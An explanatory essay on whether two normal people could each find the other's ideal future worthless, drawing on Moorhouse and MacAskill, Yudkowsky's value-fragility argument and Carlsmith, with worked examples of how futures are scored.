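# Could normal human brains develop values so different that each person's ideal future is worthless to the other?

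## The question and the terms it uses

Moral philosophers have argued since antiquity about how deeply people's values differ. In the past two decades, writers on the long-term future have considered an extreme case in which one person's values decide how humanity uses every resource it can ever reach. They ask whether other people would find anything worth having in the result.

Two hypothetical neighbours, Ruth and Daniel, both condemn theft, give to charity and want medicine to cure more diseases. But they disagree about what humanity should do with the galaxies. Ruth thinks a life is good to the extent that it feels good to the one living it, so she would turn all that matter into minds that enjoy simple, unbroken bliss. Daniel would fill the galaxies with people who lead varied lives, who struggle to make and understand things, fall in love and sometimes fail.

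Philosophers would call Ruth a hedonist about wellbeing. Daniel holds an objective list view, on which knowledge, friendship and beauty also make a life go well, whatever they feel like. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes two futures much like these. Someone with Daniel's view might think a universe of "happiness machines", blissful but without autonomy or growth, had lost almost everything of value, while someone with Ruth's view might see a universe of striving as a tremendous waste of resources that could have supported more bliss. In the present world the two views have similar practical implications, because money, education and health help people on either account.

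The question is whether two people with biologically normal brains, neither of whom is making a factual mistake, could each find the other's preferred future worthless. A person's preferred future is the one they would choose if they could decide how all reachable resources are used. "Worthless" is defined on the scale that Moorhouse and MacAskill use, where human extinction with no morally valuable successor is 0 and the best feasible future, one that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, is 1. A future is worthless to Daniel if he values it at about 0, so that he would hardly care whether humanity got that future or died out. If he thought the blissful minds in Ruth's future were so degraded that extinction would be better, he would value that future below 0, which makes it bad rather than worthless.

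The judgement also has to be mutual. Daniel might find Ruth's universe worthless while Ruth finds a fair amount of value in his, since the people in it are often happy. This one-sided case would not count as an example.

### Values, drives and reflection

In this report, to value something is to consider it good for its own sake. Most people want money only for what it buys, so money has instrumental value for them. Their ultimate values are the things they would want even if those things led to nothing further. That people have such values is an ordinary fact. As Barry Stroud noted in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, one can observe that human beings regard some things as better than others without deciding whether those things are better.

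An innate drive is a genetically specified brain circuit that marks some situations as good or bad. In *Social drives 1*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, argues that the brain has a reward function that counts pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and dozens of other things as one or the other. A drive doesn't specify an ideal future, so Ruth and Daniel could have the same drives at birth and reach their different ideals through what they later learned, felt and thought about.

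A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better according to a person's values. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that any two prospects, including gambles, can be compared under a moral view, and that these comparisons meet certain consistency conditions. For example, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. A view that meets all the conditions can be represented by a utility function. Some views don't meet them, for instance because they leave certain futures incomparable. For a person with such a view, the question "is this future worth about zero to you?" may have no clear answer.

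People also change their minds, so it matters which of their values we use to judge a future. Ruth's present values are the ones she has today. Her reflective values are the ones she would have after learning more, thinking longer and resolving her inconsistencies in ways she endorses. Some philosophers think that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value, a view Joe Carlsmith calls "idealizing subjectivism" in *On the limits of idealized values*. Carlsmith had held something like this view as a best guess, but came to doubt that it supplies an authoritative standard, partly because there may be no single idealised version of a person. Ruth might end up with different values depending on whether she first read certain books or met certain people. We can still ask what she would come to value under a given process without agreeing that she ought to defer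 to the result.

The best-known proposal built on reflective values is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a superintelligent machine, which would act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. For example, if a man hates his neighbour but hopes to outgrow the hatred, the machine would not count a wish for the neighbour's death among his real wishes. The extrapolation includes the influence people have on each other as they grow, and the machine would act only to the extent that the resulting wishes agree.

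Yudkowsky defined CEV for humankind as a whole. More recent writers also speak of one person's CEV, as Oliver Habryka does in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (April 2026). The usage is slightly awkward, because "coherent" can be taken to mean coherent with other people's wishes, in which case no individual has a CEV. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka, had read it that way. Here "a person's CEV" means that person's extrapolated wishes. Whether different people's wishes would cohere is a separate and much harder question.

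### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

The condition that neither person makes a factual mistake is important because it excludes disputes that come from false beliefs rather than different values. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Someone who hands Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't given him what he wanted. A dispute with Fred over which box to open would be about where the diamond is, not about values.

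Many moral arguments have this form. To take an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), two people may disagree over whether to legalise euthanasia only because they expect the law to have different consequences. Agreeing on the consequences would settle their dispute, but it would not settle a dispute over whether a person may ever choose death.

Instrumental and ultimate values can be hard to tell apart. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky imagines a man called Bob who may be wrong about whether a fetus is aware of the outside world. Correcting that belief could change Bob's instrumental values without changing his ultimate ones. But Bob may also have formed his whole idea of a person while confused about what consciousness is, and would define a person differently without that confusion. In that case, a factual mistake has shaped what looks like an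 ultimate value.

Suppose Daniel sees no value in Ruth's universe because he doubts that such simple minds would feel anything. Then he and Ruth disagree about consciousness, and better science or philosophy might resolve the disagreement. To test whether their values differ, we have to assume that both accept the same description of each future, including what its inhabitants feel. If Daniel grants that the minds are as blissful as Ruth believes and still sees nothing worth having in her universe, their disagreement is ultimate.

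Philosophers dispute how much real disagreement would disappear under such a test. People who believe in moral knowledge often explain false moral beliefs by ignorance of non-moral facts, an explanation Smyth (2019) criticises in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*. Conversely, people who agree may be agreeing only about means. Forethought points out that hedonists and people who think wellbeing consists in getting what one wants both want good health for everyone, although neither group thinks health is good in itself. Ruth and Daniel's shared enthusiasm for medicine is therefore weak evidence that they share ultimate values.

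Moral realism, the position that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, is a further complication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it somewhat more broadly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of those claims are true. It notes that only some accounts add independence from human thought. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, illustrates that independence by saying that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe that way. Antirealists deny that there are mind-independent moral facts, and this report counts subjectivists among them. In Stroud's account, subjectivists deny that valuing something can be correct or incorrect in the way a belief about the facts can.

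If realism is true and the moral facts settle which future is better, then at least one of Ruth and Daniel is wrong. That should not disqualify them, because "no factual mistake" has to mean no mistake about non-moral facts. Otherwise a realist could answer the question by definition, without any evidence about people. On this reading, neither realism nor antirealism answers the question, since a realist can believe that well-informed people will go on missing the moral truth, or will see it and not care, and an antirealist can believe that human beings are similar enough to end up wanting much the same things.

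### What counts as a biologically normal brain

A biologically normal brain is one that developed in the way typical of humans, without injury or recognised disorder. This definition covers people of every ordinary temperament, culture and upbringing, including those whose values were shaped by education, religion, grief or an unusual career. It excludes people whose values changed after a brain injury, as well as non-human minds such as AIs.

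Whether a brain is normal has to depend on how it developed and works. Strange values alone cannot count as evidence of disorder, because then anyone whose ideal future looked worthless to everyone else would be classed as abnormal, and the answer to the question would be no by definition.

Even so, people dispute where the boundary lies, most sharply over empathy and cruelty. Habryka's case for optimism is about people whose minds are "intact", who Habryka doubts could completely lack concern about suffering. That may be true, but it comes close to making concern for others part of what "intact" means. A commenter on the reply to Habryka treats lack of empathy as a spectrum with no sharp edge, and guesses that about 10 per cent of people are psychopaths and about 1 per cent have more sadism than empathy. Those guesses should carry little weight. The idea of a spectrum matters more, because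 it means someone has to choose where disorder begins, and an argument about normal brains is weak if a small change in that cut-off reverses its conclusion. Ruth and Daniel are useful partly because nobody would place either of them near the cut-off.

### Possible, common and lasting

People often conflate three questions: whether two normal people could have ideal futures that are worthless to each other, whether such pairs are common, and whether the gap between them would remain after both had reflected.

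One convincing case would be enough to show that this is possible, and some people describe themselves in roughly these terms. In *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, the author reports caring about other beings' experiences only insofar as they resemble human experience, and placing no value on many of the post-human futures that other people look forward to. This is some evidence that a person can sincerely hold such a view, but the question requires it to be held on both sides. The post does not show that anyone who looks forward to those futures finds the author's ideal future worthless, and one person's report of their present values is weak evidence of what they would think after long reflection.

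Whether such pairs can exist is a separate question from how common they are. The second depends on how values are distributed among people, so a single example, real or invented, cannot answer it. Habryka makes this distinction when writing about cruelty. He grants that there can be minds that would want others to suffer however long they reflected, but argues that they are rare enough that a randomly chosen person's ideal future is very likely fine.

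Whether a gap would last is the hardest of the three questions to study, because nobody has ever completed the kind of reflection involved. Answering the other two doesn't settle it. Ruth and Daniel might find each other's ideals worthless today but agree after a thousand years of thought. Two people who now want nearly the same future could also come to disagree as they notice further implications of their views. So a claim that two people's preferred futures are worthless to each other is incomplete unless it specifies whether those futures are based on their present values or the values they would hold after reflection.

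### Where the question came from

The oldest part of the question is whether moral disagreement would survive if everyone reasoned well. Tersman (2021) traces appeals to disagreement back to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks good what another thinks bad and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Modern philosophers have mostly used disagreement to argue against moral realism, though some have used it to argue for realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* records. The more exact version of the question is whether disputes would continue among people who were rational, impartial and fully informed about the non-moral facts. The abstract of a lecture, Canal-U's *The Persistence of Moral Disagreement*, discusses this version and cites studies of different cultural groups as suggesting that disputes would continue.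 However, the people in any such study are neither fully informed nor ideally rational, so applying the findings to ideal conditions requires a large extrapolation.

Those philosophers wanted to know whether people would agree, so any lasting disagreement mattered to them. They had less reason to ask how much one person would lose if another's view prevailed, since in practice no view ever prevails completely. Writers on the far future began to take seriously the possibility that one could. According to Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* warned against locking in one generation's values for all later generations, and compared the present to molten glass that people should keep fluid. Yudkowsky and others expected advanced AI to let someone, or some machine, impose their values on everything within reach, and Yudkowsky held that a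 future shaped by slightly wrong values could lose nearly all its worth. He was thinking of machines, but Carlsmith, in the essay *An even deeper atheism*, asked why the same reasoning would not apply between two humans.

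## How to measure what one person's ideal future is worth to another

To decide whether Ruth's universe is worthless to Daniel, we have to turn "almost nothing of value" into a number. Decision theorists measure how much a person values something by asking which gambles they would consider just as good. This is more useful than a rating out of ten, because nobody knows what a four would mean. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the method to the whole future.

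### Putting a number on a future

Suppose Daniel compares a guarantee of Ruth's universe with a gamble. The gamble has a probability p of leading to the best feasible future by Daniel's values, and otherwise humanity soon dies out. He will probably think the gamble is better if p is close to 1, but if p is 0, it is certain extinction. The value he assigns to Ruth's universe is the p at which he thinks the two options are equally good. If that p is 0.3, her universe is worth 0.3 to him.

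The scale measures how good Daniel thinks the futures are, so he doesn't have to be willing to take the gamble. A footnote in *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that contains Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, points out that a person can think one prospect more valuable than another and still think it wrong to choose it, perhaps because nobody should take such large risks on behalf of other people.

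If Daniel considers a future worse than extinction, no value of p will work, so we use a different gamble. It gives him the best feasible future with probability q and the bad future otherwise, and we find the q at which he thinks the gamble exactly as good as certain extinction. The bad future's value is then −q/(1 − q). If he needs a 50 per cent chance of the best future to make up for the risk, the bad one is worth −1. If he needs 90 per cent, it is worth −9, and the value falls without limit as q approaches 1.

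Moorhouse and MacAskill set a score of 1 at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by someone much better informed than we are. Anyone who could direct every reachable resource might do better than that, so Daniel's own preferred future could score above 1. It is simplest to ignore the difference and treat each person's preferred future as the top of their own scale.

Our question is about how much one person values another person's ideal future. Every pair of people has two such numbers, one in each direction. The examples below use people's present values, but the same definitions work for their reflective values. The numbers can't be added up or compared between people, because each is a fraction of a different ideal. If Daniel and Ruth each value the other's ideal future at 0.3, it doesn't follow that they would lose equally by getting it instead of their own.

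Daniel might value his sister's preferred future at 0.95 if she shares all his values except that she would have people spend somewhat more time on music and less on mathematics. The scores Ruth and Daniel would give each other's futures are harder to guess, and they can differ a great deal. If Daniel sees no value in pleasure without understanding or love, he gives Ruth's universe a 0 however much pleasure it holds. Ruth's score for his universe depends on how inefficiently it produces happiness. His universe is worth 0.5 to her if her simple minds would get twice as much pleasure out of the same matter and energy, and 0.001 if they would get a thousand times as much.

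### Empty futures, small futures and bad ones

Ruth's 0.001 and Daniel's 0 are both "about zero", but they represent very different attitudes. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. For someone whose values rise in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. By the same arithmetic, a future worth 0.00001 would be as good as 200,000 galaxies full of ideal lives, with the rest left empty. It would contain far more joy and discovery than all of human history so far, and it scores 0.00001 only because the best feasible future is so much bigger.

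Such scores can change when we learn more about the universe, even if the futures themselves stay the same. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone with values of this kind would have had to divide their score for a happy, permanent civilisation on Earth by a billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this example to argue against comparing moral theories in a way that gives every theory the same difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future.

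So a future can be worthless on this scale and still be wonderful in absolute terms. Someone who values a future at 0.00001 would prefer a one-in-50,000 chance of their ideal future to a guarantee of this one. But if the only alternative were extinction, they might care about getting it more than they had ever cared about anything. People who call a future worthless usually mean something very different, that it contains nothing worth having.

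For Ruth's universe to be worthless to Daniel in that stronger sense, the value he finds in each of its minds must be almost exactly zero. Suppose he has a faint sympathy for simple pleasures, and finds a hundred-thousandth as much value in these minds as he would get from his own best use of the same resources. If his values are proportional to resources, the 20 billion galaxies of bliss are then as good to him as 200,000 galaxies of his ideal.

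The standard example of an empty future comes from the paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible. Most people would value a universe of paperclips at 0, the same as extinction, since there is nobody in it to be happy or unhappy. But a future can score below 0, and some people would prefer the paperclips to a universe full of people. One utilitarian critic of Yudkowsky's proposal, *CEV*, thinks that carrying it out could be bad on balance if it made paperclips less likely, because a future run on humanity's extrapolated values might contain far more suffering. Someone with these priorities could rate other people's ideal futures below 0 and so prefer the worthless universe of paperclips.

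People also disagree about which side of zero a person's future falls on. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka expects a future based on Putin's reflective values to be worse than one based on Habryka's own, but far better than an empty universe. One commenter puts the expected value of Putin controlling advanced AI below that of extinction. Most of this disagreement seems to be about what Putin would choose. The commenter suspects that some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake and would go on wanting to, while Habryka thinks such wishes would rarely shape a whole universe. If they agreed on what the future contained, they might well give it similar scores. Their figures are also averages over several possible futures, so the commenter could give a negative number and still think that things would most likely go well.

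### Fussy and easygoing views

How far another person's ideal falls short by Daniel's values depends partly on how demanding those values are. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best, and fussy if it counts only a narrow range. To make this more precise, they consider the futures that could follow if humanity survives but nobody tries any harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that is. They call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5. A view is fussier the rarer mostly-great futures are among these possibilities. It counts as fussy, for example, if their probability is below 1 per cent.

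Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views are fussy, and that a "common-sense utopia" would score very low on many of them. In this utopia, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on a restored Earth or beyond it if they choose. Most people would probably say that they are easygoing, and it is natural to think that such a future would be nearly as good as anything could be.

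Moorhouse and MacAskill start with linear values, which rise in proportion to the resources devoted to them. Each region of space adds to the total independently of what happens elsewhere, so there is some best way to use a given amount of resources, and the best future repeats it everywhere. A civilisation can easily fall short of this, either by leaving most of the galaxies unused or by using them for something that yields less value per unit of resources. They think the second shortfall would usually be large, because they expect the value of different uses to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far more valuable than the rest, much as a few people are far richer than most and a few cities far larger.

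The evidence for the fat tail is suggestive at best. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky, who said something similar about the bliss that came with his epilepsy, but they suspect both men of exaggerating. They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is far smaller than a thousandfold difference in value between two uses of a galaxy. A better reason to expect large gaps is that a future civilisation could build a much wider range of minds and societies than humans have ever experienced. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if we are unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail, the average of our guesses will have one.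 This is true, but there is still a substantial chance that ordinary good uses are nearly as valuable as the best.

Bounded values approach a ceiling, so beyond some point more of a good thing adds very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that whether such values make a person easygoing depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, including any distant civilisations we will never meet, then humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total, and over such a small range the value curve is almost straight. In practice, the person would value resources linearly.

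Suppose someone wants the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, anywhere, to be as high as possible. If N lives exist whatever humanity does, with average wellbeing w, and humanity adds n lives with average wellbeing u, the overall average changes by n(u − w)/(N + n). When N is vastly larger than n, this is almost exactly n(u − w)/N, which grows in proportion to n. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show that a wide range of views that don't simply add up value come to agree with some additive view when the population unaffected by our choices is large enough. They argue that the real unaffected population may be large enough for this to matter.

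But two people can each agree with some additive view and still disagree with each other. The formula is negative whenever u is below w, so if beings elsewhere are happier on average, adding a galaxy of moderately happy people would make the universe worse by this person's values. Someone who values total wellbeing would call the same galaxy an improvement. Both people have nearly linear values, yet one person's ideal future could be bad by the other's values.

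The ceiling might instead apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere. If the ceiling is very high, the view is still close to linear across everything humanity could achieve. If it is low enough for the common-sense utopia to get at least halfway, the result depends on how a person combines good and bad things. Some people would total the good and bad things separately, apply a ceiling to the goods and a floor to the bads, and then add the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that on a symmetrical version of this view, a universe-wide civilisation would fail to be mostly great if it put even one part in 10²² of its resources, about one star system, to bad uses. If one star system of happy people is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, one star system of misery is enough to get halfway to the floor, so the total is at most halfway to the ceiling even if the good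 things reach it.

The remaining option is to subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the ceiling to what is left. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is probably easygoing, but find it hard to believe. A million galaxies of good lives and a million galaxies of equally bad ones would cancel out to 0, and adding a single star system of happy people would then make the whole future mostly great. The view might also make extinction preferable, because very bad futures could be much worse than the best ones are good. Any view based only on the difference humanity makes can also rank one gamble above another, even when the second is at least as likely to reach any given level of value for the universe as a whole.

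These are objections to a theory, but our question is about people, who can have a low ceiling without noticing or minding that it conflicts with a principle about gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention evidence that people's willingness to pay for charitable projects is often insensitive to how much good the projects do. They set it aside because it may show only that people are irrational, but it bears directly on people's present values, which may well be more easygoing than the theories philosophers find plausible. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to think that further reflection would make people's views more easygoing. It is less clear whether reflection would make an ordinary easygoing person fussy.

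People can also be fussy in different ways. If Daniel totals goods and bads separately and has a low ceiling, he is fussy because he can't tolerate even a trace of misery. He could still give a very high score to a future that devoted 99.9 per cent of the galaxies to things he found pointless, provided that nobody suffered and the rest held enough of the lives he values. If his values were linear, he would give that future about 0.001. Both versions of Daniel are fussy, but only the linear one needs other people to want almost exactly what he wants. This difference matters when people consider dividing resources among several ideals.

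A fussy view also doesn't imply that another person's ideal future will score badly. The definition of fussiness concerns futures that nobody steers towards the best outcome, whereas an ideal future is one that somebody has chosen in every detail. Forethought makes a similar point with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet flight is common because engineers aim for it. Two fussy people with the same values would aim at the same narrow target and give each other's ideals a score near 1. Fussiness makes a difference in values matter more, but it doesn't show that people's values differ.

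MacAskill has since been developing an alternative to linear values that he calls the saturation view. According to a summary by the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the view holds that variety is valuable in itself and that each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value, so the best future contains many kinds of experience. Someone who held this view could find some value in almost any ideal that included a new kind of good life. But they would give a very low score to a universe that repeated one kind of life everywhere, even a kind they liked. If Ruth's minds were all alike, they would value her universe almost as little as Daniel does.

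### Adding and multiplying

The score also depends on how a person combines the different things they care about. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. One low factor then makes the whole product low. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

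They illustrate the general effect with a toy model in which each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, so the product of N factors averages (1/2)^N, which is about 0.03 for five factors. In the five-factor case, three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. These raw products have to be rescaled to fit the scale from extinction to the best feasible future. If the future at 0.48 counts as 1, the mean rises to about 0.065, which is still very low.

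Much of the model's pessimism comes from its assumptions. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the mean product would be one sixth instead of one thirty-second. If no factor could fall below one half, the mean would be about 0.24. The model also can't represent bad futures, since a product of positive numbers can't be negative. And it draws futures at random, so it is a poor guide to what Ruth or Daniel would deliberately build. It does show that when values multiply, the weakest factor can matter more than all the others.

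In a simple illustration, two people, A and B, each choose their ideal way to spend the same fixed budget on two goods, say happiness and achievement, which cost the same per unit. A gives happiness a weight of 0.6 and achievement 0.4, while B has the weights the other way round. They differ only in how much they want each good.

Suppose first that values multiply, so that each person raises the amount of each good to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A's value is then happiness^0.6 × achievement^0.4. People get the most value by spending in proportion to their weights, so A puts 60 per cent of the budget into happiness, while B would put in 40 per cent. By B's values, A's split yields 0.6^0.4 × 0.4^0.6, or about 0.470, and B's own best split yields about 0.510. A's ideal therefore gives B 92 per cent of the value of B's own ideal.

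If values add instead, A's value is 0.6 × happiness + 0.4 × achievement. Each unit of budget gives A more value when spent on happiness, so A spends the whole budget on happiness. B gets 0.4 from that universe, which is 67 per cent of the 0.6 B would get from a universe of pure achievement. With the same weights as before, B loses a third of the value instead of a twelfth.

The results change a lot as A cares less about achievement. B's weights stay the same throughout the table, and each percentage is what one person gets from the other's ideal, as a share of their own best result.

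| A's weight on achievement | Values multiply: B's share under A's ideal | Values multiply: A's share under B's ideal | Values add: B's share under A's ideal | Values add: A's share under B's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 92% | 92% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 58% | 67% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 42% | 67% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 67% | 0% |

If A gives achievement no weight, A's universe contains none. When values multiply, this makes A's universe worthless to B, while A still gets 40 per cent from B's universe because it contains a good deal of happiness. When values add, B gets 67 per cent from A's universe of pure happiness, but A gets nothing from B's universe of pure achievement. Which person finds the other's universe worthless therefore depends on how people combine the goods they care about.

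When values multiply, a missing ingredient can therefore matter far more than a difference in how strongly people want the same things. Giving that ingredient a weight of just 0.01 preserves 12 per cent of the value for B, because the first small amount of an essential good makes a large difference.

Adding a third good shows how this could become mutual. Suppose A wants happiness and achievement, B wants happiness and wilderness, and neither gives any weight to the other's second good. If their values multiply and happiness has half the weight for each, both would devote half of their resources to happiness. Each would still find the other's universe worthless, because A's has no wilderness and B's has no achievement. If their values add instead, and happiness has slightly more than half the weight for each, both would devote everything to happiness, so their ideals would be identical even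 though each person's wants haven't changed.

Few people's values are likely to follow either formula exactly. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a universe of happy, free clones could fall "far short of ideal" for someone who cares about diversity, which is a weaker claim than saying it would be worth nothing. They also compare the product model to a person whose life goes well in every respect except for chronic pain or depression. Such a person may be much worse off for it, but we don't usually think the rest of their life is worthless. A missing ingredient makes one person's ideal worthless to another only if the second person thinks nothing else has any value without it. Daniel may think this about understanding and love, but many people probably don't think it about diversity.

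### When there is no number

Some people's values won't fit the scale. Someone might think that no chance of a better future could justify even the slightest risk of extinction when a decent future was certain. For that person, no p below 1 makes the gamble as good as the decent future. This preference violates continuity, one of the consistency conditions that Moorhouse and MacAskill assume, and the scale would give mediocre and excellent futures the same score.

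Forethought calls the assumption that people can compare any two futures "very substantive" and leaves open how often it fails. The philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that some views with gaps in their rankings still allow proper measurement. For others, a range may be enough. Daniel might be sure that Ruth's universe is no worse than extinction and no better than a one-in-ten chance of his ideal, but have no idea how to rank it against anything in between. His score for her universe is then somewhere from 0 to 0.1, which is low but not necessarily worthless.

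A more basic objection is that "the value of the future" has no clear meaning. Forethought acknowledges that some views reject the idea of impartial goodness altogether. On these views, things can be good for particular people, and there can be good friends and good knives, but it makes no sense to call a universe good independently of anyone's point of view. Moorhouse and MacAskill need impartial goodness because they apply the scale to an impartial ranking of futures. The question about Ruth and Daniel doesn't need it, because they can each have preferences about what happens to the galaxies even if no future is impartially better than another. We can use the same gambles to measure those preferences. The drawback is that people's preferences also include what they want for themselves and the people they love, so Daniel might give Ruth's universe a low score simply because he wouldn't be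 alive in it.

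## Why people who agree today might want very different universes

Ruth and Daniel could score each other's ideal futures near 0 even though they agree about almost every choice either will ever face. The best-known reason to expect such low scores is Yudkowsky's argument about machines, which Carlsmith extended to people.

### The thesis that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals in detail. The good future he pictured is still strange, and includes beings who look nothing like us, enjoy pleasures we can't imagine and live lives we could never understand. He expected a machine with the wrong goals to produce something dull and pointless.

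Yudkowsky imagines three minds, each of which has nearly all human values but lacks one. A mind without boredom finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time. A mind that doesn't care about contact with reality seeks the feelings people most enjoy. It feels as if it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. A mind that places no value on consciousness makes real discoveries, but no conscious being enjoys them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether this last mind is possible.

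In each case, he thinks the loss of that one value would ruin the whole future, much as a single zero makes a whole product zero. He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but he thinks more than one kind would.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. Every mind has some reason to try new things, since it may find something better, but most possible minds would explore only as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found. Human boredom is a desire for novelty for its own sake, which he regards as a product of our particular evolution. A mind without this desire would see no reason to acquire it.

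The essay relies on Yudkowsky's earlier blog posts for most of its defence, so how persuasive its three examples are depends on how readers react to them, and readers react differently. Daniel would agree with Yudkowsky about all three, but Ruth would be delighted with endlessly repeated bliss and wouldn't mind if the feelings of love and discovery were illusions.

### Carlsmith's argument about people

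Carlsmith noticed that real people disagree in this way. Several of his friends accept futures in which one optimal experience is repeated for ever, or in which people enjoy pleasant illusions in experience machines. If they would still accept these futures after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they are in effect paperclip maximisers. Carlsmith acknowledges that his social circle is unusual, but nobody suggests that these friends have abnormal brains.

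His essay goes on to consider a much more general argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. If two agents have even slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises extremely hard will be almost worthless to the other.
2. Any two people have at least slightly different values, and reflection would not remove all of the differences.
3. Therefore, most people's ideal futures would be almost worthless to most other people, who stand to one another roughly as paperclip maximisers do to us.

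The second premise is hard to deny for people's present values. Whether it holds for their reflective values depends on whether those values would converge, and Carlsmith calls confidence that they would a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. People have similar bodies, genes and brain structure, and share much of their upbringing, so they resemble each other more than they resemble an AI. That isn't enough to escape the first premise, which applies to any difference, however small.

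Carlsmith's examples involve very similar people. Classical utilitarians want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. The two groups read the same blogs and think in similar ways, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would seek a universe of bliss and the negative utilitarians an empty one.

These ideals are extremely different, but only one of them is worthless to the person who holds the other. The classical utilitarian values an empty universe at exactly 0, whereas a strict negative utilitarian would have no complaint about a universe of pure bliss once it existed, because it contains no suffering. Carlsmith points out in a later essay that people who care mainly about preventing suffering are fairly content with a world of paperclips or rocks.

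He also suggests that classical utilitarians might disagree about which pleasure is best. Some would fill the universe with "hedonium-1", matter arranged to produce one kind of bliss, and others with "hedonium-2". Suppose Ruth's ideal is serene contentment, and another hedonist, Maya, prefers something closer to ecstasy. If both have linear values and Maya thinks serenity is half as good as ecstasy, she gives Ruth's universe a score of 0.5, whether Ruth controls one planet or 20 billion galaxies.

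Scale alone therefore doesn't turn a small difference into a large one. Maya's score would approach 0 only if she hardly counted Ruth's serenity as pleasure, or if a search through all possible minds found a kind of ecstasy that was, for her, thousands of times better than any serenity. Maya might not know about such an ecstasy today, so she and Ruth could think they had almost the same values until someone invented minds that could feel it.

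Carlsmith takes the argument to an absurd conclusion. If even a small difference in values makes another person's ideal future worthless to Maya, she should also distrust her future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly, and she could trust only her present self to rule the universe.

Carlsmith explores this conclusion without endorsing it. He thinks that many of its assumptions are questionable, and that "tons of humans" would produce futures far better than paperclips. In a later essay, *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith 2024), he tries to imagine what various other people's ideal futures would be after reflection, and would not be surprised to find them "pretty great" by his own reflective values. He acknowledges that this is one person's hazy impression, but it is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

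The later essay also separates two claims that the argument combines: that slightly different people would end up with different values after reflection, and that slightly different values lead to very different universes. Either could be true without the other. Carlsmith suspects that small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values, so he rejects an extreme version of the first claim. He leaves the second open, and says that neither Yudkowsky's examples nor the abstract argument for fragility is enough to show when it holds.

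Different values don't always make each person's ideal future worthless to the other. Carlsmith compares an agent that wants at least one paperclip with an agent that wants as many as possible. The first would be perfectly satisfied with the second's ideal universe, but the second would get almost nothing from the first's. So some differences in values harm neither side, and others harm only one.

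### Agreement in familiar cases

If people's values differ so much, we need to explain why they agree so often. Carlsmith quotes a 2018 explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all go the same way. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

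Alexander uses "Mediocristan" for the situations where moral systems mostly agree and "Extremistan" for those where they diverge. In Mediocristan, utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. But Alexander suggests that if we followed utilitarianism to its limit, we would fill the universe with rats on heroin. If we did the same with religious morality, we would sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and with a morality of rules, we would all become libertarians.

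These moral systems agree in familiar cases because people developed all of them to fit the same judgements about those cases. Few people would have followed a moral system in which robbing the poor was right. The systems' agreement about theft is therefore weak evidence that they would agree about what to do with a galaxy, since nobody had firm judgements about galaxies when people developed them.

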